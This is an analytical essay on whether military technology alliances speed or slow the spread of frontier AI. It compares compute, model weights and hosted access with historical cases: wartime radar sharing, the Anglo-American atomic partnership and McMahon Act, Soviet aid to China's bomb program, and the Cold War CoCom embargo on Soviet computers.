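# Do Defense Technology Alliances Speed Up or Slow the Spread of Frontier AI?

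## What do defense alliances share, and what does it mean for AI to spread?

Military allies share weapons, secrets and sometimes the technology behind the weapons, and they usually try to keep the same things from their rivals. A bloc is a group of states that share military technology with each other and withhold it from others. Some blocs rest on a treaty, as NATO does, and others on little more than a signed declaration.

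Governments have begun to treat frontier models this way. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any model has reached. Such models can write software, find weaknesses in other people's software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of export controls on AI, reports that the US and China control about 90% of the computing power used to build and run frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models are American or Chinese (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Other states mostly get the technology from one of these two countries, so it matters a good deal what each of them passes on and to whom.

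AI spreads when more states or groups become able to run it (use) or build it (production). An alliance can enable all its members to run a system without enabling any of them to build it.

### The parts that can change hands

To make a frontier model, a developer first collects and cleans huge amounts of text, images and other data. The next stage, pre-training, usually needs the most computing. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months while the training program adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to reduce its errors. Post-training refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers. Finally, the developer adds tools, filters and an interface, and releases the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds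 of millions of dollars. Running the finished model also takes chips, and more than it used to, because recent models gain much of their ability by working through a problem at length before they answer.

Five things in this process can pass from one state to another, and they behave very differently once they have.

Compute, the specialized chips and data centers that train and run models, is the hardest to copy. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the typical size at the frontier in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Buying one does not teach the buyer to make the chips. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making them are each controlled by one to three companies worldwide, whereas the nuclear goods that supplier states restrict have between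 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Whether the supplier can take compute back depends on where the chips are. A cloud company can cut off a customer who rents chips in its data centers, but chips that a supplier has sold and shipped stay with the buyer. The supplier can then only withhold the next generation, which gives it some leverage because AI chips go out of date quickly. Belfield also describes chips that would start a large training run only after every participating government had approved it cryptographically, but in 2024 that was still a research idea.

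Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model without the developer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive, so a copy costs almost nothing, however much the original cost. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains. Theft is just as permanent, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival who steals weights could wipe out what may be years of technological lead. But Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to run and adapt, so a small state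 that downloads Kimi K3 still has to buy or rent the machines.

Hosted access means using a model over the internet while it runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. The user never receives the weights, and the provider can switch off access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls the host keeps: monitoring use, limiting it, updating the safeguards, revoking access and discontinuing the model. The host has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. Of the five parts, hosted access is the quickest to give and to take away. A government can end it within days, as the US order on two of Anthropic's models showed in June 2026.

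Some capability can spread through hosted access, because any customer can question a model, collect its outputs, and use them to train a weaker one, a method called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it speeds up the spread of capabilities that others already have. Closing the customer's account afterwards does not remove what the copying model has learned.

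Training know-how is the hardest part to describe precisely, because much of it is tacit, learned by doing the work and not fully conveyed by documents. Examples include spotting early that a months-long run is going wrong and keeping tens of thousands of chips working together. Woodward and Rogoyski count the leading laboratories' accumulated know-how among the things a newcomer needs, and add that money alone does not buy it. Developers of the most advanced models also publish little about how they work. Know-how therefore spreads slowly, as people change jobs or work on joint projects. Nobody can take it back from a person who has it, and that person can move abroad.

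The last part is the military system built on a model, such as an agent that hunts for intruders on a network or a program that sorts intelligence reports. Whether sharing such a system spreads AI depends on how it gets access to the model. If it sends requests to a hosted model, it stops working when the host cuts it off. If a government holds the weights, it can adapt the model to classified data and deploy it without a vendor, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes for the US military. An ally that receives a finished system with the weights inside could keep it running for years, but the ally would be no closer to training the next model, and its copy would become outdated.

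### Five kinds of arrangement

Blocs share these parts, or hold them back, through arrangements that often overlap, since the same states tend to belong to several.

- In a secret-sharing pact, members exchange classified information. The best-known example is the Five Eyes, through which the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand pool intelligence.
- In a co-development program, two or more states design and build a system together. The F-35 fighter is American-led, with partners in three tiers that differ, Belfield writes, in how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get access. Part of AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the US, also belongs here.
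- In a joint export-control regime, members agree on what to keep from outsiders. An export control is a legal requirement for government permission before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners. CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc, is the classic case.
- In a supply-chain coalition, members try to secure the materials, factories and energy that a technology needs. The US-led Pax Silica does this for AI, and it grew from 7 signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, by the count in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).
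- In shared use of one supplier's models, allies rely on the same company. NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in a November 2026 exercise with OpenAI's help, as Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reported.

The names of these arrangements are a poor guide to what their members share. An export-control regime only withholds technology. Shared use of a supplier's models will usually mean hosted access, however close the military relationship. Co-development is the most likely of the five to pass on know-how, because engineers from several countries work on the same thing, although the F-35's tiers show that partners in one program can receive very different amounts. Pax Silica is the loosest case. It covers minerals, chips, energy and data centers, and it is not a military pact, though many of its members are American allies. Bean's *The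 Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends it but reports that critics call it non-binding and unfocused and point out that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Ten countries, including the US and India, signed a further declaration in November 2026 that treats the protection of AI supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

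### Faster or slower for whom?

The question of whether alliances speed up or slow the spread of AI needs separate answers for allies, rivals and everyone else. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, treated these groups differently. It covered advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the framework gave eighteen close allies preferential access, placed near-total restrictions on countries under arms embargoes, and capped the computing power that all other countries could import. Some states that considered themselves allies were in the capped group and complained. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so there are no results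 to measure.

Even on paper, the "preferential" treatment of the eighteen allies was mostly an advantage relative to other countries. Compared with having no rule, they would have gained only if chips that others could not buy had gone to them instead. In blocs, an ally can often be far better off than a rival and still be no better off than it would have been in an open market.

The direct effect on rivals is delay, but a state that cannot buy a technology also has more reason to learn to make it. Countries outside both camps may face caps or conditions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export terms and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for its AI partnership with Washington. These countries may also benefit if suppliers in two competing blocs both want their business.

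### Running a model without being able to build one

Britain is an example of a country that uses frontier AI without producing it. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, routinely runs other countries' models. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarize. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and cross, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading American models to step 28.5. British officials therefore know these systems well, but Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the US and China, Britain included, is credibly on the way to an independent frontier capability. Britain's main gap is more likely compute and the money to pay for it than skilled people, since Belfield lists AI talent as something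 Britain could contribute to a joint allied project.

Britain's access to the models it tests is also more secure for some than for others. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3's weights can keep them, whatever Beijing or Moonshot decides later. The American models in the comparison are closed, and Washington has shown that it can shut British testers out. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) wrote in October, relaying reports in *The Telegraph*, that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced US models and then reversed the decision. Britain has long depended on the United States in a similar way for the Trident missiles its nuclear submarines carry.

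### Three tests

Three questions help to sort out what a given arrangement did.

The technology's spread inside the bloc should be counted separately for use and production. Good evidence of use is that an ally relies on the capability in ordinary work, which a single exercise can't establish. Good evidence of production is that an ally later builds something comparable without the leading state's help.

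*Did outsiders get it later than they otherwise would have?* The natural measure is the lag between the first model to reach a capability level and a given follower's first model to match it. Followers trail leaders even when nobody is trying to stop them, so a lag alone doesn't show that the bloc slowed anyone down. The bloc's effect is the difference between the actual lag and the lag there would have been without the restrictions. Nobody can observe the second lag, so it has to be estimated from indirect evidence, such as how fast the follower was moving before the controls began or how it did with similar goods that the bloc didn't restrict.

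AI adds a complication because the compute needed to match any fixed level of capability keeps falling. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve it roughly every eight months. At that rate, a follower who waits two years needs about an eighth of the leader's original compute, before counting any improvement in chips. A bloc that keeps compute from a rival therefore delays it at each level of capability, and the value of the restrictions depends on how long that delay lasts. They can even speed the rival up if they push it into building an industry that it would not otherwise have had.

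After sharing AI with an ally, the leading state can withdraw hosted access within days, but it cannot withdraw model weights stored on someone else's machines. Chips and finished weapons fall in between, because the recipient keeps them but may depend on the supplier for replacements and updates. A capability is concentrated if few states can build it or if one state can withdraw it from the others, so a capability can spread and become more concentrated at the same time. If all 32 NATO members came to depend on one American company's hosted models, use would have spread across the alliance, but the US government could end it with a single order.

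The question is about the leading state's power to withdraw access, whether or not it wants to use that power. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a strong commercial reason to keep foreign customers connected. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this but point out that the June 2026 order overrode that incentive.

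## What happened when allies shared radar and nuclear secrets?

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States shared frontier technology with each other. In 1940 Britain gave the Americans its best radar device. From 1943 the Americans let British scientists join the project to build an atomic bomb, but Congress ended that access in 1946. Britain then built its own bomb alone, which makes this a rare example of what an ally loses when the leading state stops sharing.

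### A radar device in a tin trunk

A radar set sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. At wavelengths of about ten centimeters, the antenna is small enough to fit in an aircraft, but in 1939 no air force had a powerful enough source at those wavelengths. In early 1940 John Randall and Henry Boot, physicists at Birmingham University, got kilowatts from the cavity magnetron, a hollowed-out metal block in which electrons circling in a magnetic field produce strong radio waves. Inventors in France, Russia and Japan had built cavity magnetrons earlier, as IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019) points out, but nobody there had pursued them. Albert Hull, an American at General Electric, had invented the original, simpler magnetron during a search that began in 1916.

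Britain's lead was in engineering. Randall and Boot's magnetron was a laboratory instrument that sat between the poles of a large electromagnet and produced little power when run continuously. Engineers at the Wembley laboratories of Britain's General Electric Company heard about it in April 1940. According to the IET, the British engineering institution, they turned it into a sealed tube that produced powerful pulses, with a permanent magnet and a new kind of cathode. They tested the prototype on 29 June.

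Britain, at war and short of factory capacity, wanted magnetrons in bulk. Its government hesitated at first (Brittain, 1985, *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*), but in September 1940 it sent a mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard to Washington with a magnetron. The device produced about ten kilowatts at a wavelength of ten centimeters, according to Military Wiki's *Tizard Mission*. One member of the mission, the radar physicist Edward Bowen, stayed in America and showed company engineers that it worked. The Bell Telephone Company made thirty magnetrons that October and more than a million by the end of the war.

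Fourteen months before the US entered the war, the American government chose the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as the home of a new radar laboratory, the Radiation Laboratory, according to MIT News' *RadLab evolves into modern RLE*. Allied scientists had developed airborne radar sets by early 1941, according to Imperial College London's *The Tizard Mission*. The laboratory had 3,897 staff in August 1945, according to the encyclopedia article *MIT Radiation Laboratory*. Brittain puts total American wartime spending on radar at more than two billion dollars.

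Britain gave the US a working cavity magnetron and sent a man who understood it, and within a few weeks the US was making its own. It could move that quickly in large part because it already had Hull's work on magnetrons, large electrical companies and money. A poorer ally with the same sample could not have put it to use. It is hard to say how long the Americans would have taken without British help, since they already had most of what they needed.

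Germany also got the magnetron in February 1943, when its forces shot down a British bomber near Rotterdam and recovered the radar set on board. German engineers built copies, but too late to matter much. Britain would have run that risk even without an American partner, because a country that flies a device over enemy territory will eventually lose one.

### Sharing the science of the bomb but not the plants

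In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in thinking through an atomic bomb. By 1943 the Americans were spending far more, and Britain had become the junior partner. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the terms for working together on the project, which had the British cover name "Tube Alloys", at Quebec on August 19, 1943. The preamble to the Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) says that pooling talent would speed up the project and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. They agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it.

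They also agreed that scientists in the two countries who worked on the same research and development subject would exchange everything. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, exchange would depend on case-by-case arrangements that a joint committee had to approve. In practice, British scientists learned a great deal working at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but the Americans kept them out of Hanford, where reactors made plutonium. Britain therefore came out of the war with people who knew how a bomb worked but no way to make the fissile material for one.

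At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". After Roosevelt's death, Congress, which had not seen the Hyde Park memorandum, passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. The act ended the promised collaboration by making it a crime to pass restricted atomic information to any foreign country, including Britain. The crime could carry the death penalty.

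Clement Attlee's government decided in 1947 to build a British atomic bomb. The program took roughly 11 per cent of the Ministry of Supply's budget between 1946 and 1952, according to the UK Defence Journal. On October 3, 1952, Britain exploded a device of about 25 kilotons off the Australian coast.

That was a little over seven years after the first American test, but the McMahon Act did not cause all of the delay. Britain had no plutonium plant in 1945 and waited two years to commit to a bomb. It then took five years to go from decision to test, compared with four for the Soviet Union and six for France, according to the dates in Matthew Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. If the Americans had kept sharing information, including about plants, and Britain had started in earnest at the end of 1945 and moved at the Soviet pace, it would have tested in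 about 1950. A fair guess is that the cutoff delayed the British test by two or three years. A much earlier British bomb would have required American plutonium.

Some of the engineers thought the cutoff had helped them. Christopher Hinton, who ran the construction of the production plants, believed it would make the British think for themselves, and his colleague Leonard Owen praised the McMahon Act after the 1952 test. People who succeed despite a setback tend to say it helped them. The cutoff was also less complete than the Act's text suggests. In 1948 the two governments agreed to exchange information in a few limited fields, and *Underground Testing* (2010), from the history blog Automatic Ballpoint, argues that close cooperation continued out of sight until 1958. Britain was therefore still getting some American help, and a complete break would probably have delayed it by more than two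 or three years.

### What reopened the door

Four weeks after Britain's first fission test, the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, and Britain was behind again. In 1954 Churchill's cabinet decided that Britain would build its own. Britain first achieved the yield it wanted on November 8, 1957, with a 1.8-megaton test over Christmas Island, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. The lag of five years was shorter than it had been for the fission bomb, even though the hydrogen bomb was harder to build and Britain had no official American help with the design.

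In July 1958, after Congress had amended the McMahon Act of 1946, the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement and began exchanging weapon designs. The dates only partly support the common account that Britain earned this by succeeding alone. Eisenhower had long regarded the McMahon Act as a mistake. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957, and three weeks later, two weeks before Britain's November test, Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to change the law.

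Britain's earlier success did matter, because Congress's amendment let the US share weapon-design information only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain, which had five years' experience with fission bombs, was the only ally that qualified. France tested a bomb in 1960 but still did not get comparable help, because Washington distrusted de Gaulle's policy. Independent success was therefore necessary under the American rule but not sufficient. The Soviet threat made the US willing to share.

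The rule makes sense for the supplier, because sharing a secret with a country that already knows most of it adds little to the number of countries that can build the weapon. But it also meant that the leading state shared the most with the ally that least needed help, and that an ally wanting help with production first had to show it could produce the weapon on its own.

### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled the Nazis to Britain, began passing British bomb research to Soviet intelligence in 1941, two years before the Quebec Agreement. American officials relied on British vetting when he came to the US with the British mission at the end of 1943. He reached Los Alamos in August 1944, and in 1945 he gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet device, tested in August 1949, closely copied that bomb.

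Klaus Fuchs's spying is some evidence that secrets shared with an ally can reach a rival. Without the alliance, he would have had only British work to betray, and that work did not include a finished plutonium bomb. But Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, both Americans, also passed secrets from Los Alamos to Moscow. Some of the design would therefore have leaked from a purely American laboratory, though without Fuchs's unusually thorough account.

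The leak also helped the Soviet Union less than it might seem, because the bomb's design was never the main obstacle. According to Fuhrmann's dissertation, producing nuclear material is by far the hardest stage of building a bomb. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union had to mine uranium, build a reactor and separate plutonium. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. The McMahon Act was supposed to keep nuclear secrets from the Soviet Union, which still had a bomb in 1949. Britain, an ally that the act also cut off, didn't have one until 1952.

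Fuchs's spying harmed Britain a second time. In late 1949, American and British officials were discussing a return to close atomic cooperation, but the talks collapsed after he confessed in January 1950.

### Moscow helps Beijing, then stops

The Soviet Union went further than the US had by helping its ally with production plants. In October 1957 Moscow promised China technical help with atomic weapons, including a sample bomb. According to Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), from 1958 to 1960 it "loaned" China key components for a uranium-enrichment plant at Lanzhou and plutonium-reprocessing plants at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. Moscow did this partly because, after a crisis over Taiwan in 1958, it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland and wanted China better able to deter one.

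The alliance soured quickly. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership told Beijing that it would not send the sample bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it recalled its specialists. Chinese engineers finished the Lanzhou plant themselves. It produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, and China tested a bomb made with that uranium in October.

The Lanzhou plant used gaseous diffusion, which separates the useful kind of uranium by pumping a gas through thousands of fine filters. The six countries that have made this method work took an average of 4.8 years from starting the program to producing their first enriched uranium. China took almost six years from the start of Soviet aid to weapons-grade material, which is a later milestone. The Soviet withdrawal may have delayed China by a year, but hardly by much more. Moscow stopped its aid only after the most important transfers, and it could not take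 back the components or the training.

China then passed the technology on to Pakistan. Between 1981 and 1986 it provided highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design, and its technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was running. From 1987 to 2002 Pakistan supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Soviet officials who agreed to help China, a treaty ally, in 1957 had unknowingly started a chain of transfers that ended with North Korea's nuclear test in 2006.

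### Help and bombs in the statistics

Two transfers may not be typical, but Kroenig tested the idea on countries worldwide from 1945 to 2000. He counted a state as a recipient of "sensitive nuclear assistance" if another state had helped it design or build nuclear weapons, given it significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or helped it build enrichment or reprocessing plants. At least two sources had to confirm each case. He found twelve recipients, not including wartime Britain, and France was a supplier to five of them.

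His data contain 5,901 entries, one per country per year, for 156 countries. He used a Cox proportional-hazards model to estimate how much each factor multiplies the yearly risk that a state without the bomb acquires one. With wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government held constant, sensitive assistance raised that risk by 711 percent, to about eight times what it would be without assistance. Among the 18 states that had a weapons program, the increase was 338 percent. When he compared recipients only with similar non-recipients, it exceeded 1,200 percent.

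These effects are very large but rest on very few cases. Nine states acquired the bomb in the period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Kroenig reports in a footnote that the effect is no longer statistically significant if he drops any two of the three. He also cites Egypt as a state that failed because no supplier would help it substantially, but his own list has France helping it with reprocessing from 1980.

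A more serious objection is that states already seeking a bomb attract the help. In the table below, the dates of first help are Kroenig's. The other dates come from the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, as reproduced in Fuhrmann's dissertation. The table leaves out the US, which had no earlier bomb to learn from.

| State | Program began | First sensitive help | First bomb | Years taken |
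|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1945 | none | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | none counted | 1952 | 5 |
| South Africa | 1974 | none | 1979 | 5 |
| France | 1954 | none | 1960 | 6 |
| China | 1955 | 1958 | 1964 | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | 1959 | 1971 | 13 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1974 | 1987 | 15 |
| India | 1964 | none | 1988 | 24 |

Scholars disagree about several of these years. Kroenig dates Israel's first bomb to 1967 and Pakistan's to 1990, and India exploded a "peaceful" device in 1974. But in all three cases where help led to a bomb, the program came first, though by only a year in Israel. The states that got help were also slower than most of the others. Help may still have mattered, because China, Israel and Pakistan had weaker industry than Britain or France and might not have built a bomb for decades, if ever, without it. In Kroenig's model, industrial capacity matters even more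 than assistance, multiplying the hazard about thirty-one times. Help seems to have worked mainly as a substitute for an industrial base that the recipient lacked, and only in states that had already decided to build a bomb.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) makes a much broader claim. Drawing on more than 2,000 peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, it concludes that even civilian help such as training scientists or supplying research reactors makes a state more likely to start a weapons program and to complete one, especially if the state faces security threats. In Fuhrmann's earlier dissertation, each additional agreement raised the hazard of starting a program by 11 or 12 percent, depending on how he dated the programs. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year it began its program by his dating. Fuhrmann puts the resulting increase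 in the hazard at 88 percent (11 times 8), but the model's effects multiply, so it should be about 130 percent.

Fuhrmann's 11 percent estimate appears only after he controls for other factors. With agreements alone in the model, it is below 2 percent. His table of the most frequent recipients includes Japan (122 agreements), Italy (112) and Luxembourg (63), none of which is on his list of weapons programs. Having a military rival raised the hazard by 868 percent, far more than any single agreement did. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence* (2010). Kroenig had already found in a 2009 paper that help with building reactors was associated with a lower chance of getting the bomb in every model, though the result was statistically significant in only some.

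Miller (2017) makes the fullest counterargument in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He counts 28 states that built or inherited power reactors and never pursued weapons. Of the states that did pursue them after 1954, only five had begun a nuclear energy program first, and only Argentina had a reactor already running. Five others, including France and South Africa, began building power reactors after they had started pursuing weapons. Miller studies energy programs, while Fuhrmann studies agreements, so both results can be true, but the order of events fits Miller's view better. He doesn't deny that reactors bring skills, but he argues that two political effects offset them: foreign intelligence services watch a country with reactors more closely, and the country has more to lose from sanctions, since thirty-one countries run nuclear energy programs but only twelve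 make the fuel rods for the most common reactor type.

The statistics therefore suggest that if a state already wants nuclear weapons, helping it with the hardest production step probably makes it much more likely to get them. General cooperation in the surrounding science probably has much less effect, and it can give the supplier leverage over the recipient.

Alliances influence which states get nuclear help. Fuhrmann found in a companion study that suppliers give civilian nuclear help partly to strengthen their allies. Kroenig found that suppliers give sensitive nuclear help most readily to states with which they share an enemy. They give it less readily the more powerful they are relative to the recipient, because a strong state loses more freedom of action when weak ones get the bomb. American behavior after 1945 fits that pattern. Alliances can also remove a state's desire for a bomb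 by offering it protection.

### The three tests, and what changes with AI

Radar was the clear success in spreading technology within an alliance, since the US could both use and make the magnetron within weeks of receiving it from Britain. Britain gained some knowledge from its atomic partnership with the US but had to develop production on its own. China gained production capability from its nuclear partnership with the Soviet Union, which shared the knowledge that the US withheld from Britain.

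The record on delaying outsiders is poor. Cutting off Britain did not visibly slow the Soviet Union, which relied on its own plants and spies. American secrecy at Hanford may have slowed it a little, but there is no good way to measure the effect.

Congress and the Soviet leadership could stop further deliveries, which delayed the ally by perhaps one to three years, but neither managed to take back a capability it had already shared.

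Three differences limit how far these lessons carry over to AI.

AI models are much easier to copy than radar or nuclear weapons. Bell needed factories to turn one magnetron into a million, and Soviet engineers needed a reactor to turn Fuchs's description into a bomb, but stolen model weights are already the finished product. A leak through an ally with weak security would therefore do more damage than Fuchs did, which is a good reason for a leading state to keep the weights at home and offer allies hosted access. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the American bombs stationed in Europe, which allied pilots would fly only after an American president had released them.

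Private companies also own the AI technology. In 1946 the American government owned the bomb, the plants and the secrets, and foreigners got nothing unless officials decided to share. AI developers routinely sell to foreign customers unless a government stops them, as Washington did in June 2026. A modern McMahon Act would cut off paying users in dozens of countries, so it would meet far more resistance at home. And unlike plutonium, model weights can be released to everyone by a company in the rival bloc, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

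Finally, AI has no fixed physical bottleneck like fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a basic bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and that amount hardly changes. Compute is the closest counterpart, but the quantity needed to match a given model keeps shrinking, and followers rent and buy it on the open market. A well-funded AI follower would therefore probably need less than Britain's seven years to reach a fixed level of capability, though the frontier will have moved again by then, as it did in 1952.

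## Did joint embargoes slow rivals in the Cold War and after?

The United States could protect its plutonium plants on its own, but British, West German and later Japanese firms also sold machine tools, steel pipe and computers. An embargo on these goods by the United States alone would mostly have shifted Soviet purchases to allied firms, so from 1950 to 1994 Western governments ran a joint embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom).

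### How CoCom worked

CoCom opened in Paris on January 1, 1950, with seven members: the US, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. West Germany, Canada and others soon joined, and Japan, Greece and Turkey brought the total to fifteen members by 1953. Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral and made some of the controlled goods, stayed out but cooperated informally.

No treaty bound CoCom's members. The founding talks were so secret that the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted whether a written agreement had ever existed. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organization, because France and others would refuse to acknowledge it publicly.

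CoCom's members agreed on three lists, covering weapons, nuclear goods, and industrial goods with possible military uses. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list, which divided goods into those that were embargoed, those that members could sell up to a set quantity, and those that they could sell freely if they tracked how the buyer used them. Each government enforced the lists on its own firms under its own laws. CoCom itself had about a dozen staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, according to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989).

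A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek an exception. Delegates considered these requests every week, and a single objection could block one. They blocked only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The US objected in 30 of those 31 cases, yet it also filed around 40 percent of all requests, probably because American firms were often the preferred or only makers of the computers that communist buyers wanted. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up 63 percent of the 1977 total. A government could also approve a refused sale by citing its national interest, and governments did so about a dozen times in thirty years.

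### Why the allies kept arguing

The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and then shrank to 118 by July 1958. US aid explains part of this change. In 1949 Western Europe received $6.3 billion in US aid, while its trade with the East was worth $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Under the Battle Act of 1951, countries that sold embargoed goods could lose their aid, but Washington never withdrew it on those grounds.

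The members also disagreed about the embargo's purpose. Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment*, distinguishes a strategic embargo, which covers goods of real military use, from economic warfare, which tries to hold back the rival's whole economy. American officials wanted economic warfare for much of the 1950s and 1960s and again in the early 1980s. Their allies would accept only a strategic embargo because they had more trade to lose. Trade with the East was 1.7 percent of American exports but between 2 and 6 percent of the trade of the larger European countries.

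Each side also suspected the other of using security as an excuse to help its own firms. French officials complained that countries that did not make a product blocked its sale until they could. According to *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023), allies believed by the 1980s that Washington was defining listed products so that controls covered European and Japanese exports but not American ones. American firms had grievances too. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, and CoCom refused. Investigators found that the French had already sold such machines there without asking.

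The pipe embargo of 1962 shows how little a divided alliance could do. Washington wanted to stop the Friendship pipeline, which would carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe and to the Red Army troops there. It knew that Britain would veto a CoCom embargo on large steel pipe, so it went through NATO instead. West Germany forced its firms to cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The pipeline opened about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe mills.

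### The Soviet computer gap

The embargo centered on computers, and the Soviet Union was clearly behind in them. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more in internal memory, four to six years in microprocessors and over ten years in high-performance disk storage. The lead was measured by when each country first delivered an equivalent civilian product, and counting quality and volume would have added several years. Non-communist companies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that.

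Much Soviet computing equipment was copied from American designs. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes the Ryad series, the bloc's main family of large computers, as in effect a reverse-engineered IBM System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. Moscow hoped that copying would save time and money, but the *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a CIA memorandum, found the project at least three years behind schedule. Another CIA assessment judged that IBM's documents, many of them openly available, had helped the copying effort more than IBM's machines had. It estimated that Soviet general-purpose computers were about seven years behind in the mid-1970s and expected the gap to grow because the bloc had committed itself to following IBM's designs. Soviet versions of American microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals.

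The Soviet Union also stole on a large scale. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, handed over some 4,000 documents on how the theft worked. Soviet ministries submitted requests, a Military-Industrial Commission ranked them, and the intelligence services tried to fill them. A second program, under the Ministry of Foreign Trade, diverted Western manufacturing and test equipment into weapons factories. Wrubel cites American estimates that as many as 5,000 Soviet military research projects benefited, and that agents had collected 30,000 pieces of equipment and 40,000 technical documents since the late 1970s. The Pentagon publicized such numbers while campaigning for tighter controls, and they don't measure how useful the items were. Still, an effort of this size suggests that the embargo was keeping out things Moscow wanted and that it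 leaked badly.

The CIA gave nine reasons for the gap, and the embargo was not among them. Its reasons included central planning, secrecy between Soviet institutes, managers who gained nothing by taking risks, and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information. But the agency thought that a complete factory or detailed production know-how from abroad could narrow a particular gap, at least for a while.

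In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union bought one such factory, a complete Japanese plant for making plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that withstands radiation. The suppliers handed it over at Yerevan in December 1976, with enough documentation to build more like it. The plant was rated to produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first eighteen months it made fewer than eight million, under 5 percent of its rated output for that period. The CIA was told that the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals. The Japanese firm stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it delivered the plant.

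The European and Japanese officials whom the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed thought the Soviet Union would have bought only a little more without CoCom, because it exported too little to pay for more Western goods. These officials wanted more trade, which gave them a reason to play down the embargo's effect, but their view fits the Yerevan evidence. A fair guess is that the embargo added one to three years to the Soviet lag in chips by keeping out the best production equipment, and that most of the lag would have existed anyway because of problems in Soviet industry.

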